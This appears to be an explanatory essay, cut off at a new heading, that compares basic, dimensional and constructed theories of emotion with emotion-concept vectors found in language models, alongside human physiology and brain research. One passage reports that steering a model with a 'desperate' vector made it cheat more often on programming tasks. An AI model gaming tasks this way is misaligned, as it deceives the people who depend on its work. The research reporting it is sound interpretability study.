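# Which theory of human emotion should an AI model's internal affect representations match?

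## What are a language model's affect representations, and what does it mean for them to match a theory?

Psychologists use "affect" to mean feeling in the broad sense, including moods, pleasantness and unpleasantness, and named emotions such as fear. Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, have internal patterns that correspond to emotions and influence what they write. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found such patterns for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5, then a leading Anthropic model. They also compared how the patterns are arranged with what psychologists have found in people. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), another group extended the comparison to openly available models to find out whether the patterns are specific to Claude's training.

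Such comparisons are difficult because psychologists do not agree on what human emotions are. Barrett and Lida write in *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields* that, after some 150 years, scientists agree on little except that emotions deserve study. Some researchers regard fear as one of a few evolved kinds of emotion, others as a position on scales such as pleasantness, and others as something each brain constructs from bodily sensation and learned concepts. A model could fit one of these accounts and not the others. It could also fit an account in only one respect, because "match" has several meanings.

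### How a text predictor comes to represent fear

A language model is a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers arranged in layers. It predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers give the network an enormous body of writing, most of it by people (fiction, news, forum threads, conversations), and adjust its numbers slightly to reduce its prediction errors.

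The network can learn about emotions from this text without labels, because emotions help it predict words. For example, if a woman in a story notices a stranger behind her on a dark street, a network that has captured the link between threat, fear and flight will give "hurried" a higher probability than "strolled", which reduces its errors. Sofroniew and colleagues make the same point by noting that a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one.

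In the second stage, post-training, developers turn the text predictor into an assistant by training it to write the part of one particular character, helpful and honest, in conversation with a user. They cannot specify what the character should do in every situation, so where their instructions run out, the network falls back on what it learned about people in pretraining. The assistant may therefore express concern or enthusiasm that no developer planned. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter companion for general readers, compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions shape the performance. The comparison explains how knowledge about a character's fear can change what the character says, but it is not evidence that the model itself is afraid.

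While a language model processes a token, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations. We can treat the list as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A concept can then correspond to a direction in that space, which researchers call a vector. To find the direction for "afraid", Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write short stories about frightened characters, averaged the activations the stories produced, and subtracted the average for all the emotions on their list.

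A researcher can use the vector to take a reading at any token of any text. If *h* is the list of activations at that token and *v* is the "afraid" vector, the reading is the product *h · v*, found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. A vector used this way is called a probe. Sofroniew and colleagues tried their probes on messages that mention no emotion, such as one in which a user reports taking a certain dose of Tylenol for back pain. As the dose increased from safe to life-threatening, the reading for "afraid" rose and the reading for "calm" fell, although the rest of the wording stayed the same. In another version, the user is cheerful, free of pain and asking for more tablets. Raising the dose in that message from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams raised the reading for "terrified", mainly in the later layers, where the network combines the number with its context.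 The user in that message is not frightened, so the reading followed the danger in the situation rather than the user's mood.

A probe can show only that a pattern is correlated with something, so researchers test whether the pattern affects the model's output by steering, which means replacing *h* with *h + αv* while the network is running, where *α* sets the strength. Sofroniew and colleagues measured strength relative to the average length of the activations at that layer, so a strength of 0.5 adds a vector half that length. Steering with an emotion's vector made the model write text in keeping with that emotion, and steering with the "desperate" vector also made it cheat more often on programming tasks. They use the term "functional emotions" for expression and behaviour that are modelled on those of a person under an emotion and driven by the model's emotion concepts. The term does not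 imply that the model feels anything.

### Which part of fear a model study measures

When the woman on the dark street is afraid, the word "fear" covers four things. The first is a state of her body and brain, in which her heart pounds and brain circuits prepare her to run. The second is her outward expression, such as her quickened step and widened eyes, which a passer-by can see. The third is her experience, or what the fear feels like to her. The fourth is her concept of fear, which is her knowledge of what fear is, what sets it off and what frightened people tend to do. She has this concept even when she isn't afraid.

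In *How should neuroscience study emotions?* (2017), the neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs argues that much confusion comes from failing to distinguish emotional states from concepts and experiences of emotion. He points out that studying people's concepts of planets means studying people, while studying planets themselves takes a telescope. He thinks his hissing cat is in a state of fear, though it probably has no concept of fear, and nobody knows how to establish whether it experiences fear.

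The opposite case, a concept without the state, exists in at least one person. Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, describes S.M., a patient whose amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, was completely damaged on both sides. She did not learn to fear a signal that came before something unpleasant, as people ordinarily do, and she readily handled snakes and spiders. She also seemed not to experience fear. Yet she could describe fear perfectly well, including its causes and how frightened people behave. In this respect, Adolphs writes, she had "just what a large language model would also have".

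Studies of emotion vectors measure a model's emotion concepts and how those concepts affect its output. They do not measure a bodily state, since a model has no body, and they have no access to experience. The comparison with S.M. is right in this respect, but her knowledge of fear did not make her back away from the snakes, whereas the concept in Claude changes what Claude does. A model's emotion concepts therefore do more than store the meanings of emotion words. Whether that makes them something like an emotion state depends on how one defines a state.

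Not everyone accepts the fourfold division. In *What is An Emotion?* (2019), a published debate among Adolphs, Mlodinow and the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, Adolphs told Barrett that hers was a theory of conscious feelings and not of emotion itself. Barrett called this a common misperception. In her view, a concept of fear that the brain assembles in the moment already prepares the body to act, so the concept is part of the emotional state. By 2026 Adolphs had changed his objection, and he now describes her account as a theory of emotion concepts. If Barrett is right, a finding about concepts bears directly on emotion, but if Adolphs is right, it bears only on what people and machines know about emotion. Even a reader who rejects the division as a picture of the mind can use it to say what an experiment measured.

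### Three theories of fear, and the idea of appraisal

In basic emotion theory, fear is one of a small number of separate emotions that evolved to deal with recurring life tasks, such as escaping danger. In *An Argument for Basic Emotions*, Ekman (1992) claims that each has its own signal, bodily changes and typical causes, and expects every instance of fear to share a core.

In dimensional theory, fear is a region in a space defined by a few continuous scales, usually valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a state is) and arousal (how activated or calm it is). In *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, Russell (1980) arranged emotion words in a circle on these two scales, with pleasure at 0 degrees, arousal at 90, distress at 135 and displeasure at 180. Fear falls in the unpleasant, activated quarter.

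According to Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, the brain creates each instance of fear anew, using concepts learned from past experience to interpret signals from the body and the surroundings. Two instances may have little in common physically but both count as fear because a human mind treats them as similar.

Some of these theories are easier to combine than others. Evidence for universal facial expressions led Ekman to give up his earlier belief that a single scale from pleasant to unpleasant could capture the differences among emotions. But Adolphs thinks we don't have to choose between separate emotions and dimensions, since distinct brain circuits can produce distinct emotions that still share features such as valence. Barrett has also worked on the dimensional side, and *The Structure of Current Affect* (Barrett and Russell, 1999) put the number of dimensions needed to describe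 affect at two. The sharpest conflict is between basic and constructed emotion. When van Heijst and colleagues tried to reconcile the two, using one to explain bodily states and the other to explain feelings, the reply in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion* was that the theories are "intrinsically irreconcilable" and need different methods of evaluation.

A further idea, appraisal, turns up in discussions of all three. An appraisal is a person's evaluation of a situation, and psychologists describe it on scales such as these:

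- how pleasant the situation is;
- how certain the person is about what is happening;
- how much control the person has;
- how much effort it will take;
- who is responsible.

The woman on the dark street finds her situation unpleasant, uncertain and largely out of her control, and she is afraid. If the stranger snatches her bag, she knows what has happened and whom to blame, and she is more likely to feel angry. Researchers disagree about the role appraisals play in emotion. Some think appraisals cause emotions, and Ekman lists a fast, automatic appraisal as one characteristic of a basic emotion. Barrett and Lida treat appraisals as descriptions of how a person experiences the situation, one of many features of an emotional episode.

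### Four senses of "match"

Researchers most readily compare models with theories on *structure*. A model matches a theory in structure if its representations of emotions are arranged as the theory predicts, with the same ones close together and the same ones far apart. In Claude, the vector for fear groups with the one for anxiety and lies at the other end of the main axis from joy, and the two main axes roughly follow valence and arousal, as in Russell's circle. Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this surprising, and they expect that a much simpler program that only turns words into vectors might show something similar. Structure is therefore the easiest kind of match to achieve, because a network can learn the arrangement from how people write about emotions without sharing anything else with them.

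A match in *mechanism* is stricter, because it requires the same kind of process to produce the emotion. Adolphs describes one such process in rodents. Cells in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, add up the evidence that a shadow overhead is getting closer. Cells in the periaqueductal grey, also in the midbrain, read out the total, and once it crosses a threshold the mouse freezes or runs, depending on how near it is to a hiding place. Nothing found in Claude looks much like this. Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign that persistent activity maintains an emotional state. The vectors encode whichever emotion matters for the current passage, and the network recovers earlier ones by attending back over the text, which a brain cannot do.

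The system described in Barrett's theory of constructed emotion only partly resembles a language model. Like a language model, it predicts from past experience using learned concepts. But in her account the predictions exist to regulate a body and meet its needs before they arise, and a language model has no body to keep alive.

A model's representations could also match a theory in *function*, meaning that they have the same causes and the same effects on behaviour, whatever the machinery. Adolphs said in the debate with Barrett that an artificial heart is a heart because it pumps blood. He defines emotion states by their function too, and allows that even robots could in principle have them. The "afraid" vector fits some features on his provisional list fairly well and others badly. Its activation grows with the size of the threat, and adding the vector changes what the model writes, but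 the activation does not persist after its trigger as an animal's fear does. Anthropic uses "functional emotions" differently, to mean expression and behaviour modelled on a person's and driven by the model's internal emotion concepts, without requiring a state that persists.

Barrett objects that an emotion has no single function to match. Anger can remove an obstacle, help someone win a negotiation or make a person look powerful. Leonard Mlodinow, the physicist who moderated the debate, asked both scientists about a person who walks faster after seeing a threatening figure on a dark street and a fruit fly that walks faster after being threatened. Adolphs saw fear in both. Barrett replied that using the same name for both gives false confidence that studying the fly will explain the human. They would presumably disagree in the same way about an experiment on a language model, so even a functional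 match depends in part on the theory one starts from.

In the remaining sense, *target*, a theory is a standard that developers test a model against or train it towards, whether or not the model already fits it. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (Parks, Atluru et al., 2025) shows how the choice of theory affects the tests. If people build emotion categories partly from concepts learned in context, as Barrett believes, then a test that uses short scenes without context and one set of labels for every culture may measure the wrong thing. For someone who follows Ekman, "fear" could be a good answer key for the scene on the dark street. Anthropic suggests choosing pretraining text that contains healthy patterns of emotional regulation, such as resilience under pressure. That is also a target, but it comes from ideas about good conduct and mental health rather than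 from any of the three theories.

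## Are there a few basic emotions, each with its own signature?

Using "fear" as the right label for a scene in an answer key presupposes that fear is a definite kind of thing. Basic emotion theory is the best-known defence of that assumption. Someone could accept Ekman's claim that there are separate emotions but reject his view that they evolved, because all children might learn similar lessons about danger and loss as they grow up. Ekman admits that even a universal facial expression could come from shared learning. For example, all babies use the same muscles to spit out bad food, so they could all come to make that face at anything distasteful. He thinks this kind of explanation works much less well for the smile.

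### What makes an emotion basic

In the 1970s Ekman explained emotions with "affect programmes", an idea he took from the psychologist Silvan Tomkins. An affect programme is an inherited mechanism that, once triggered, sets off the expression and bodily changes of one emotion together. By 1992 he no longer based his theory on this idea and instead proposed nine characteristics that he expected every basic emotion to share. His evidence was much stronger for some than for others.

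| Characteristic | What Ekman expected | His evidence in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Universal signal | Each emotion has its own expression, usually in the face | Strong for anger, fear, enjoyment, sadness and disgust; weaker for surprise and contempt |
| Presence in other primates | Related animals make similar expressions | Some for fear and anger, mostly old and casual |
| Distinctive physiology | Each emotion has its own bodily and brain activity | Bodily patterns for anger, fear and disgust, perhaps sadness |
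| Universal causes | The same broad kind of event sets it off everywhere, such as losing someone important for sadness | Interviews and questionnaires, with little direct observation |
| Coherence | Face, body and brain change together | Contradictory |
| Quick onset | It can start in a fraction of a second | Some, from faces and physiology |
| Brief duration | It usually lasts seconds | Preliminary |
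| Automatic appraisal | A fast evaluation, often unconscious, can trigger it | Mostly an inference from the speed of the response |
| Unbidden occurrence | It happens to people without their choosing it | Mostly an inference from the other characteristics |

Three of Ekman's characteristics, the signal, the physiology and the causes, distinguish one emotion from another. The others mainly separate emotions from moods, such as irritability, that last for hours or days. Ekman applied the list to anger, fear, sadness, enjoyment, disgust and surprise, and thought that contempt, shame, guilt, embarrassment and awe might also qualify. He did not recognize any non-basic emotions. He considered jealousy, for example, a "plot" involving three people rather than an emotion, in which the rejected partner may feel anger, sadness or fear.

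Ekman treated each basic emotion as a family of related states. He and his colleague Wallace Friesen described more than 60 expressions of anger, all with the brows lowered and drawn together, the upper eyelids raised and the lips tight. He attributed the variations to learning and circumstances and the shared core mainly to evolution, and he held that the boundaries between families are not fuzzy. The theory therefore allows anger to vary a great deal, as long as all instances of it share something that sets them apart from fear.

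The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp reached a similar view without relying on faces. He argued that mammals inherit seven emotional systems deep in the brain: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic (or grief) and play. His evidence came from animal experiments, including some in which electrically stimulating a particular site makes an animal attack or flee. The interpretation of such behaviour is open to dispute. Some researchers link sadness to a brain area involved in the cries of infant animals separated from their mothers, but Lindquist, Wager and colleagues note in *The brain basis of emotion* that scientists question whether the cries express an unpleasant feeling at all.

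According to Barrett and Westlin (2021), researchers can test whether an emotion is basic by checking whether an observer can diagnose it from a unique, coordinated set of changes in the body, face and posture. Researchers have looked for such sets in the body, the brain and the face.

### Does each emotion have a bodily signature?

Ekman expected emotions to produce different changes in the autonomic nervous system, which controls the heart, blood vessels and sweat glands. He reasoned that emotions prepare people to act. If anger prepared our ancestors to fight, blood should flow to the hands, and if fear prepared them to flee, it should flow to the large muscles. He thought enjoyment and surprise might have no pattern of their own, since neither calls for urgent action.

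Ekman, Levenson and Friesen (1983), in *Autonomic Nervous System Activity Distinguishes among Emotions*, tested twelve professional actors and four scientists who studied the face. They measured heart rate, the temperature of a finger on each hand, the skin's electrical resistance (which falls with sweating) and muscle tension in the forearm. Each participant did two tasks for each of six emotions. In one, they relived a past experience of the emotion for 30 seconds. In the other, the experimenters told them which facial muscles to move, without asking for an emotion. For fear, participants raised their brows and pulled them together, raised their upper eyelids, and stretched their lips back towards their ears. They held each face for ten seconds, with a mirror and a coach to help.

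Heart rate rose by about 8 beats a minute in both anger and fear, compared with 2.6 in happiness. In the face-making task, participants' fingers were colder in fear than in anger, which fits the idea that blood goes to the hands in anger. When participants relived emotions, skin resistance fell more in sadness than in the other negative emotions, although one outlying participant strongly influenced that figure.

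These results came from selected trials. Ekman and colleagues used a face-making trial only if video showed that the participant had moved the right muscles, and a reliving trial only if the participant reported feeling the intended emotion at moderate strength or more, with no other emotion close to it. That left 86.5% of the data from the first task and 55.8% from the second. When they included all the data, the differences among the negative emotions disappeared, leaving only the difference between positive and negative emotions. They concluded that researchers must check whether an emotion has occurred, which is reasonable, since a participant who felt nothing can't reveal the pattern of anger. But the signatures appeared only in strong, unmixed instances, and much everyday anger is weaker and mixed with other emotions.

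Ekman reported in 1992 that his group had replicated the findings in several experiments, including one with the Minangkabau of West Sumatra. His collaborator Robert Levenson claimed in *Autonomic Nervous System Differences among Emotions* that the evidence now supported "a limited set of autonomic differences among emotions".

If the signatures are real, they should also appear when researchers pool results from many laboratories. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, including Barrett, 2018) pooled 202 studies of emotions induced in healthy adults in the laboratory. The studies gave 739 effect sizes, each measuring how far a bodily response such as heart rate, blood pressure or sweating moved from the person's resting level. The paper compared two hypotheses. If emotions have "fingerprints", anger should produce much the same changes in every study,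 and other emotions should produce different ones. If each emotion is a "population" of varied instances, the changes in anger should differ widely and overlap with those in fear, because shouting in anger places different demands on the body than sitting and seething.

On average, 59.4% of the bodily measures increased during emotion, but the pattern of increases did not clearly distinguish any emotion from the others. Results also varied across studies. For 54% of the effects, at least 30% of the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance in sampling. The method of inducing the emotion, such as films or imagery, explained little of this variation. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results made the average effects even smaller.

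This is strong evidence against a simple signature that any laboratory could pick up, but weaker evidence against a complicated one. The studies yielded fewer than four effect sizes each on average, and about a third of all the effect sizes concerned heart rate alone. Looking for a pattern across heart, skin and breathing would require far more studies that measured all three at once. Coverage of the emotions was also uneven, with 286 effects for anger and only 51 for disgust. Levenson also argues that laboratory methods such as showing still pictures may be too weak to produce real emotion. Siegel and colleagues reply that if researchers blamed every failure on weak emotion or poor method, no result could ever count against the theory. They believe the body varies because situations demand different actions, but the meta-analysis could not test this directly because few of the studies varied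 the situation systematically.

Some later work has found partial regularities. In *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions*, healthy older adults watched film clips chosen to produce five emotions, and researchers looked for recurring bodily states without using information about which clip was playing. The states occurred more often during some clips than others. However, everyone saw the clips in the same order, so tiredness or another effect of the order could have contributed.

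### Does each emotion have a brain signature?

Ekman did not think every emotion needed its own bodily signature, but he thought each must have brain activity found in no other mental state. He argued that an emotion could not change expression, memory and expectations together unless the brain organised the change. In 1992 he admitted that he was "reaching far beyond the data".

Many neuroscientists tested a simpler version of the idea, in which each emotion has its own brain region. They linked fear to the amygdala, disgust to the insula, anger to the orbitofrontal cortex (just above the eyes) and sadness to the anterior cingulate cortex. In 2012 Lindquist and colleagues checked these claims against brain-scanning studies published from 1990 to 2007. They asked whether each region was active whenever its emotion occurred, and whether it was active for no other emotion. Every region that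 responded to one emotion also responded to at least one other.

The evidence did not support a simple link between the amygdala and fear. The amygdala was more consistently active when people saw fear in others than when they saw other emotions, but when people felt emotions themselves, it responded most consistently to disgust. Lindquist and colleagues think it responds to things that are novel, uncertain or otherwise important, which would include many frightening things. They also cite studies in which people preparing to give a public speech showed less amygdala activity, and in which rats avoided a dangerous place without needing the amygdala. The insula was active when people saw disgust, but other studies have found it active during stomach distension and orgasm, which suggests a broader role in sensing the body. The claim about anger had partial support, because the left orbitofrontal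 cortex was more likely to be active during anger than during other emotions, but so were other areas on the left side of the brain.

Most of this evidence counts against the idea that each emotion has its own brain region. Ekman required only a distinctive pattern, which could spread over many regions or involve small groups of cells that a scanner can't separate. The meta-analysis counted activity anywhere within 10 millimetres of a point as a hit, so it could not resolve circuits as small as those Adolphs describes in the mouse midbrain. *The neurobiological basis of affect is consistent with psychological construction theory* looked beyond single regions and examined the patterns of brain response as well as their strength. It reports eight tests on which the theories made different predictions, using scans of people experiencing emotions such as anger, sadness and happiness. It concludes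 that the emotions share a common neural basis and that the rest of the brain response differs mainly from person to person.

### Why a successful classifier does not settle the question

Classifiers, which are programs that learn to sort examples into categories, give defenders of brain signatures a better argument than single regions do. Kragel and LaBar in 2015, and Saarimäki and colleagues in 2016, trained classifiers on people's brain activity during different emotions. The classifiers could then identify the emotion from activity they had not been trained on. If a program can tell fear from anger, it seems that each must have a signature.

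Clark-Polner, Barrett and colleagues replied in 2016 and 2017 that this does not follow, because the pattern a classifier learns need not be present in any instance of the emotion. In a made-up example, six brain areas are each either active or inactive. Every instance of anger activates exactly one of areas 1, 2 and 3, each equally often. Every instance of fear activates exactly one of areas 4, 5 and 6.

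1. The program averages the anger scans. The result is ⅓ in each of areas 1 to 3 and 0 in the others. The fear average is the reverse.
2. A new anger scan arrives with only area 1 active. The program compares it with both averages by adding up the squared differences. The distance to the anger average is (⅔)² + (⅓)² + (⅓)² = ⅔. The distance to the fear average is 1² + 3 × (⅓)² = 1⅓. The scan is closer to anger, so the program labels it correctly.
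3. The same sum works for every scan, so the program is right every time. Yet no scan looks like the anger average, and an angry episode that activates area 1 has no active area in common with one that activates area 2.
4. An instance can even lack the pattern altogether. Suppose fear activated two of its three areas each time, so that its average was ⅔ in each. A new angry episode with no active areas would be ⅓ from the anger average and 1⅓ from the fear average. The program would correctly call it anger, although it has none of the activity in the anger pattern.

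Siegel and colleagues make the same point with the average American family size, which was 3.13 in 2014, although no family has 3.13 members.

The argument shows that accurate classification is compatible with both theories. A classifier would also succeed if every instance of anger shared a core, so researchers have to measure how much instances of the same emotion differ to decide between the theories. The argument doesn't rule out separate emotions, though. In the example, anger and fear never activate the same areas, so they would be different even if nobody had words for them. This is a problem for the constructionist claim that the boundaries between emotions depend on the people doing the grouping. A classifier that kept working across people, situations and laboratories would be evidence for real boundaries, even if the instances of each emotion shared no core.

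It is less clear whether classifiers find a signature for each emotion. *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* looked for patterns that would identify emotions across many brain-scanning studies, on the hypothesis that they come from interactions among networks that also serve attention, memory and other general functions. For bodily responses, Siegel and colleagues reported that two groups used the same music and films and each trained a classifier that told emotions apart, but the patterns they found did not agree. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* points out that researchers usually start from the emotion labels and choose films or music that separate them as clearly as possible. The classifier then learns to tell apart cases the researchers picked as typical, and may never be given mild, mixed or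 unusual ones.

### Do people in an emotion make the predicted face?

Much of basic emotion theory's fame comes from studies in which people in different cultures match faces to emotion words. These studies test whether people recognize expressions, but not whether someone who is afraid makes the fear face.

Ekman thought there were a few basic emotions, each with its own signature, but he allowed that people may suppress an expression or feel an emotion too weakly to produce one. Both qualifications are plausible, but they make the prediction hard to test, because someone who reports fear with a still face might be hiding it or might be only slightly afraid. He also found an exception. Amusement, relief, pride in achievement and contentment all produce the same smile, in which the muscles around the eyes tighten as well as those that lift the lips. He suggested that our ancestors may have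 needed to know only that someone was in a good state, not which one.

Electrical recordings from facial muscles don't help much either. Researchers most often record the muscle that draws the brows together and the one that pulls up the corners of the mouth. Siegel and colleagues left these recordings out of their meta-analysis partly because activity in these two muscles mainly reflects how pleasant or unpleasant a state is. A muscle that raises the upper lip may be more closely tied to disgust, but they found too few studies to test this.

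In 2019 Barrett, Adolphs and three colleagues reviewed the wider evidence on faces. They concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but also make many other faces in those states and scowl when they are not angry. This conclusion is more convincing because Barrett and Adolphs disagree about what emotions are. In 2021 Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols pooled studies that had measured both emotion and expression, and found that the predicted expression usually did not appear.

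The 2019 review found that angry people often don't scowl and that people who aren't angry sometimes do, so an observer can't safely infer anger from a scowl or calm from its absence. This is more damaging than missing expressions alone would be. If angry people scowled only one time in four but nobody else ever scowled, every scowl would still mean anger.

### What defenders of separate emotions now hold

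Ekman (1999), in *Facial Expressions*, addressed eight challenges to the evidence for universal expressions and conceded that thirty years of research had sharpened the argument without convincing everyone. Since then, many who believe in separate emotions have given up parts of his version. One revised version, which *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* calls the prototype view, holds that each emotion has a typical bodily pattern from which individual instances may depart. This fits the evidence of variation better than the claim that every instance shares a common core. But the typical pattern must still be distinctive enough to identify the emotion, and the bodily meta-analysis found no such pattern.

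Dacher Keltner, whose early findings on embarrassment Ekman cited in 1992, later developed semantic space theory with Alan Cowen. Their theory replaces Ekman's short list of emotions and sharp boundaries with many categories joined by gradual transitions. Adolphs keeps separate emotions but identifies them by their functions and brain circuits. The evidence on human faces does little to weaken his position or Panksepp's, because neither requires a frightened person to look frightened.

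## Can emotions be described by a few dimensions such as pleasantness and arousal?

Measures that fail to distinguish one emotion from another often still distinguish pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones, as Ekman's bodily measurements did once he included all his data. Dimensional theorists therefore think valence, or pleasantness, is a better starting point than categories such as fear or anger. Most add arousal, and some add several more dimensions.

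### How Russell got his circle

When Russell published his circumplex model in 1980, most psychologists described emotion using six to twelve independent scales, such as sadness, anxiety, anger and elation. On that view, knowing that someone is very sad doesn't help us predict whether they are elated. Russell thought that emotions were systematically related to one another, both in what people feel and in what they know about feelings. He tested this idea with 28 words, including "happy", "tense", "gloomy" and "sleepy".

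He asked 36 students to sort the words into eight categories, such as pleasure, excitement and distress, and then to arrange the categories around a circle with opposite feelings facing each other. Ten students produced exactly the order he had predicted, and most others came fairly close. He then used the students' sorting to give each word an angle on the circle. For "happy", 21 students chose pleasure, 8 excitement, 5 contentment and 2 arousal, which puts the word at 7.8 degrees, slightly to the excited side of pleasure.

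This task assumes a circle, so Russell also used one that doesn't. He gave the words on cards to 34 students who had never taken a psychology course and asked them to group similar feelings together, first into 4 groups, then into 7, 10 and 13. Words that a student kept putting together counted as similar. Multidimensional scaling then placed the words as points in a space, with similar words close together. Stress, a measure of how badly the distances fit the judgements, fell from 0.288 with one dimension to 0.073 with two, then only slowly, to 0.053 with three and 0.022 with six. Extra dimensions can't raise the stress and may lower it merely by fitting noise, so Russell stopped at two. The words lay in a rough ring, with pleasant ones opposite unpleasant ones and agitated ones opposite sleepy ones, although he had asked the students only about similarity.

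He made a third map from direct ratings of each word's pleasantness and arousal. Each map accounted for 94% or 95% of the variation in the others.

On the finished circle, pleasure is at 0 degrees and the angles increase anticlockwise through arousal at 90. For a feeling at angle *θ* and distance *r* from the centre:

*valence = r cos θ*

*arousal = r sin θ*

The distance *r* stands for intensity, so a mild feeling lies near the centre and a neutral state at the centre itself. With *r* set to 1, the edge of the circle, five of Russell's words have these positions:

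| Word | Angle | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 7.8° | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Excited | 48.6° | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Alarmed | 96.5° | −0.11 | 0.99 |
| Sad | 207.5° | −0.89 | −0.46 |
| Calm | 316.2° | 0.72 | −0.69 |

Han, The COVID-Dynamic Team and Adolphs (2024), in *A shared structure for emotion experiences from narratives, videos and everyday life*, argue that studies like these measure what people take a word to mean, because a single word is unlikely to stir much emotion in a reader. But Russell also had some evidence about feelings. He asked 343 students how accurately each of 518 adjectives described how they had felt so far that day. He then ran a principal component analysis on the 28 words (two of them replaced by synonyms). The two main directions accounted for 45.8% of the variation, and the words again fell roughly in a circle. The next three directions together added only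 13.1%.

Russell concluded that people interpret their own state with the same mental map they use to judge a word or a face. But the students answered on a form made of English words, so the relations among those words may have shaped their answers instead. As Russell acknowledged, psychologists had already debated this problem with personality questionnaires. His data could not settle it for emotion.

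### Valence and arousal, or positive and negative affect?

Multidimensional scaling sets the distances between words but does not determine which directions to name. In 1985 David Watson and Auke Tellegen proposed a pair of axes rotated 45 degrees from Russell's. In *There is no happiness in positive affect*, LaRowe, Bohlen and Williams describe these axes as "positive affect", which runs from excited to sluggish, and "negative affect", which runs from distressed to relaxed. Watson and Tellegen chose them because they pass through the densest clusters of words, according to Penn State's textbook chapter *Dimensional Models*.

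To convert from Russell's axes to theirs, one can use two sums:

*positive affect = (valence + arousal) / √2*

*negative affect = (arousal − valence) / √2*

Rotating the axes moves "happy" from (0.99, 0.14) to (0.80, −0.60) and "sad" from (−0.89, −0.46) to (−0.95, 0.30), but the distance between them is 1.97 on both Russell's axes and the rotated ones. Rotation also preserves the distance between every other pair of words. Since the scaling method uses only distances, it fits the students' judgements equally well with either pair of axes. Principal component analysis can't distinguish between them either, because rotating the axes within a plane does not change how much variation the plane accounts for.

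In 1980 Russell pointed out that turning his axes by 45 degrees would produce one scale from excitement to depression and another from distress to contentment, and he called the two descriptions complementary. The disagreement is about causes. Watson and his colleagues came to believe that the high ends of their axes reflect two biological systems of activation. If they are right, sluggishness is the absence of one kind of activation rather than a feeling opposite to excitement. Judgements about words can't test that claim. Brain scans might, but Mattek, Burr and colleagues concluded in *Identifying the Representational Structure of Affect Using fMRI* (2020) that it was best to examine their data with valence, arousal, positivity and negativity together, which doesn't favour either side.

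Watson and his colleagues also reported in *The Two General Activation Systems of Affect* (1999) that the circumplex does not fit people's self-reports closely. Its dimensions were not entirely independent, and only pleasant and unpleasant feelings behaved as complete opposites. Yik, Russell and Barrett (1999) compared four published schemes of this kind in *Structure of self-reported current affect* and found that they overlapped greatly but not perfectly. Yik (2009) estimated in *Studying affect among the Chinese* that unpleasant feelings lie 167 degrees from pleasant ones instead of 180, and activated feelings 85 degrees from pleasant ones instead of 90. These departures are small, and a plane still describes the data reasonably well.

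Watson and Tellegen's labels have caused more confusion than their axes. Many readers took "positive affect" to mean every pleasant feeling. Because the model treats positive and negative affect as independent, they concluded that happiness and sadness are unrelated, although the model treats them as near opposites. LaRowe and colleagues reviewed a random sample of 140 research articles and found signs of this mistake in more than half of those that used the rotated model. In 1999, Watson's group suggested "positive activation" and "negative activation" as clearer names, but few researchers adopted them.

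### How many dimensions are enough?

Barrett and Russell described emotions with two dimensions, pleasure and arousal, but Russell had earlier used three. In 1977 he and Albert Mehrabian showed that people could also reliably rate emotion words for dominance, from feeling in control to feeling controlled. By 1980 Russell had set dominance aside because he thought it describes what people believe about an emotion's causes or consequences, not the emotion itself. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) compared a language model's emotion vectors with the 1977 ratings and found a similar circular layout. Dominance explained a small but significant part of the variation that pleasure and arousal missed.

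The number of dimensions therefore depends partly on what a researcher counts as part of an emotion. Johnny Fontaine and colleagues used a broad definition in 2007. They asked speakers of English, French and Dutch which appraisals, bodily changes, expressions and urges to act go with 24 emotion words. They needed four dimensions to describe the answers: pleasantness, control, arousal and unpredictability. Control accounted for more of the variation than arousal did.

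Skerry and Saxe (2015), in *Neural Representations of Emotion Are Organized around Abstract Event Features*, compared a longer list of appraisals with basic emotions and with valence and arousal. They wrote 200 short stories in which a character would feel one of 20 emotions. In one of them, an airline loses a woman's camping gear and refuses to pay for it. Readers who had to pick one label from the 20 chose the intended one 65% of the time, against 5% by chance. Other people then rated every story in one of three ways:

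- how positive or negative the character found the situation, and how arousing;
- how far the character felt each of six basic emotions;
- 38 features of the event, such as whether someone had caused it on purpose.

A program given only the 38 features picked the right emotion for 57% of the stories. It did reliably better than programs given the valence and arousal ratings or the basic emotion ratings, although the basic emotion ratings came closer to its accuracy than valence and arousal did.

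Skerry and Saxe also scanned 22 people while they read the stories. For each kind of rating, they measured how far apart every pair of the 20 emotions was. They did the same for activity patterns in brain regions that people use to think about other minds, and checked whether the two sets of distances agreed. In one region behind the forehead, the average correlation was 0.08 for the event features, 0.06 for valence and arousal, and 0.05 for the basic emotions. Having 38 features didn't automatically give the event ratings an advantage, because the method doesn't adjust any weights to fit the brain data. The correlations are tiny, but scans of individuals are noisy, and the event features' correlation rose to 0.28 when they pooled the participants.

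This is limited evidence against the dimensional view. Pleasantness was one of the 38 features, so the result shows that valence and arousal are not enough, not that they are irrelevant. A set of only ten features also did nearly as well as all 38. The participants were reading about other people's emotions, so Adolphs would count this as a study of emotion concepts rather than emotion states. The event features also did worse than simple word counts in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, where *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system* reports a map-like code for emotion, tested with faces and phrases that people had rated for valence and arousal.

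### Many categories without sharp boundaries

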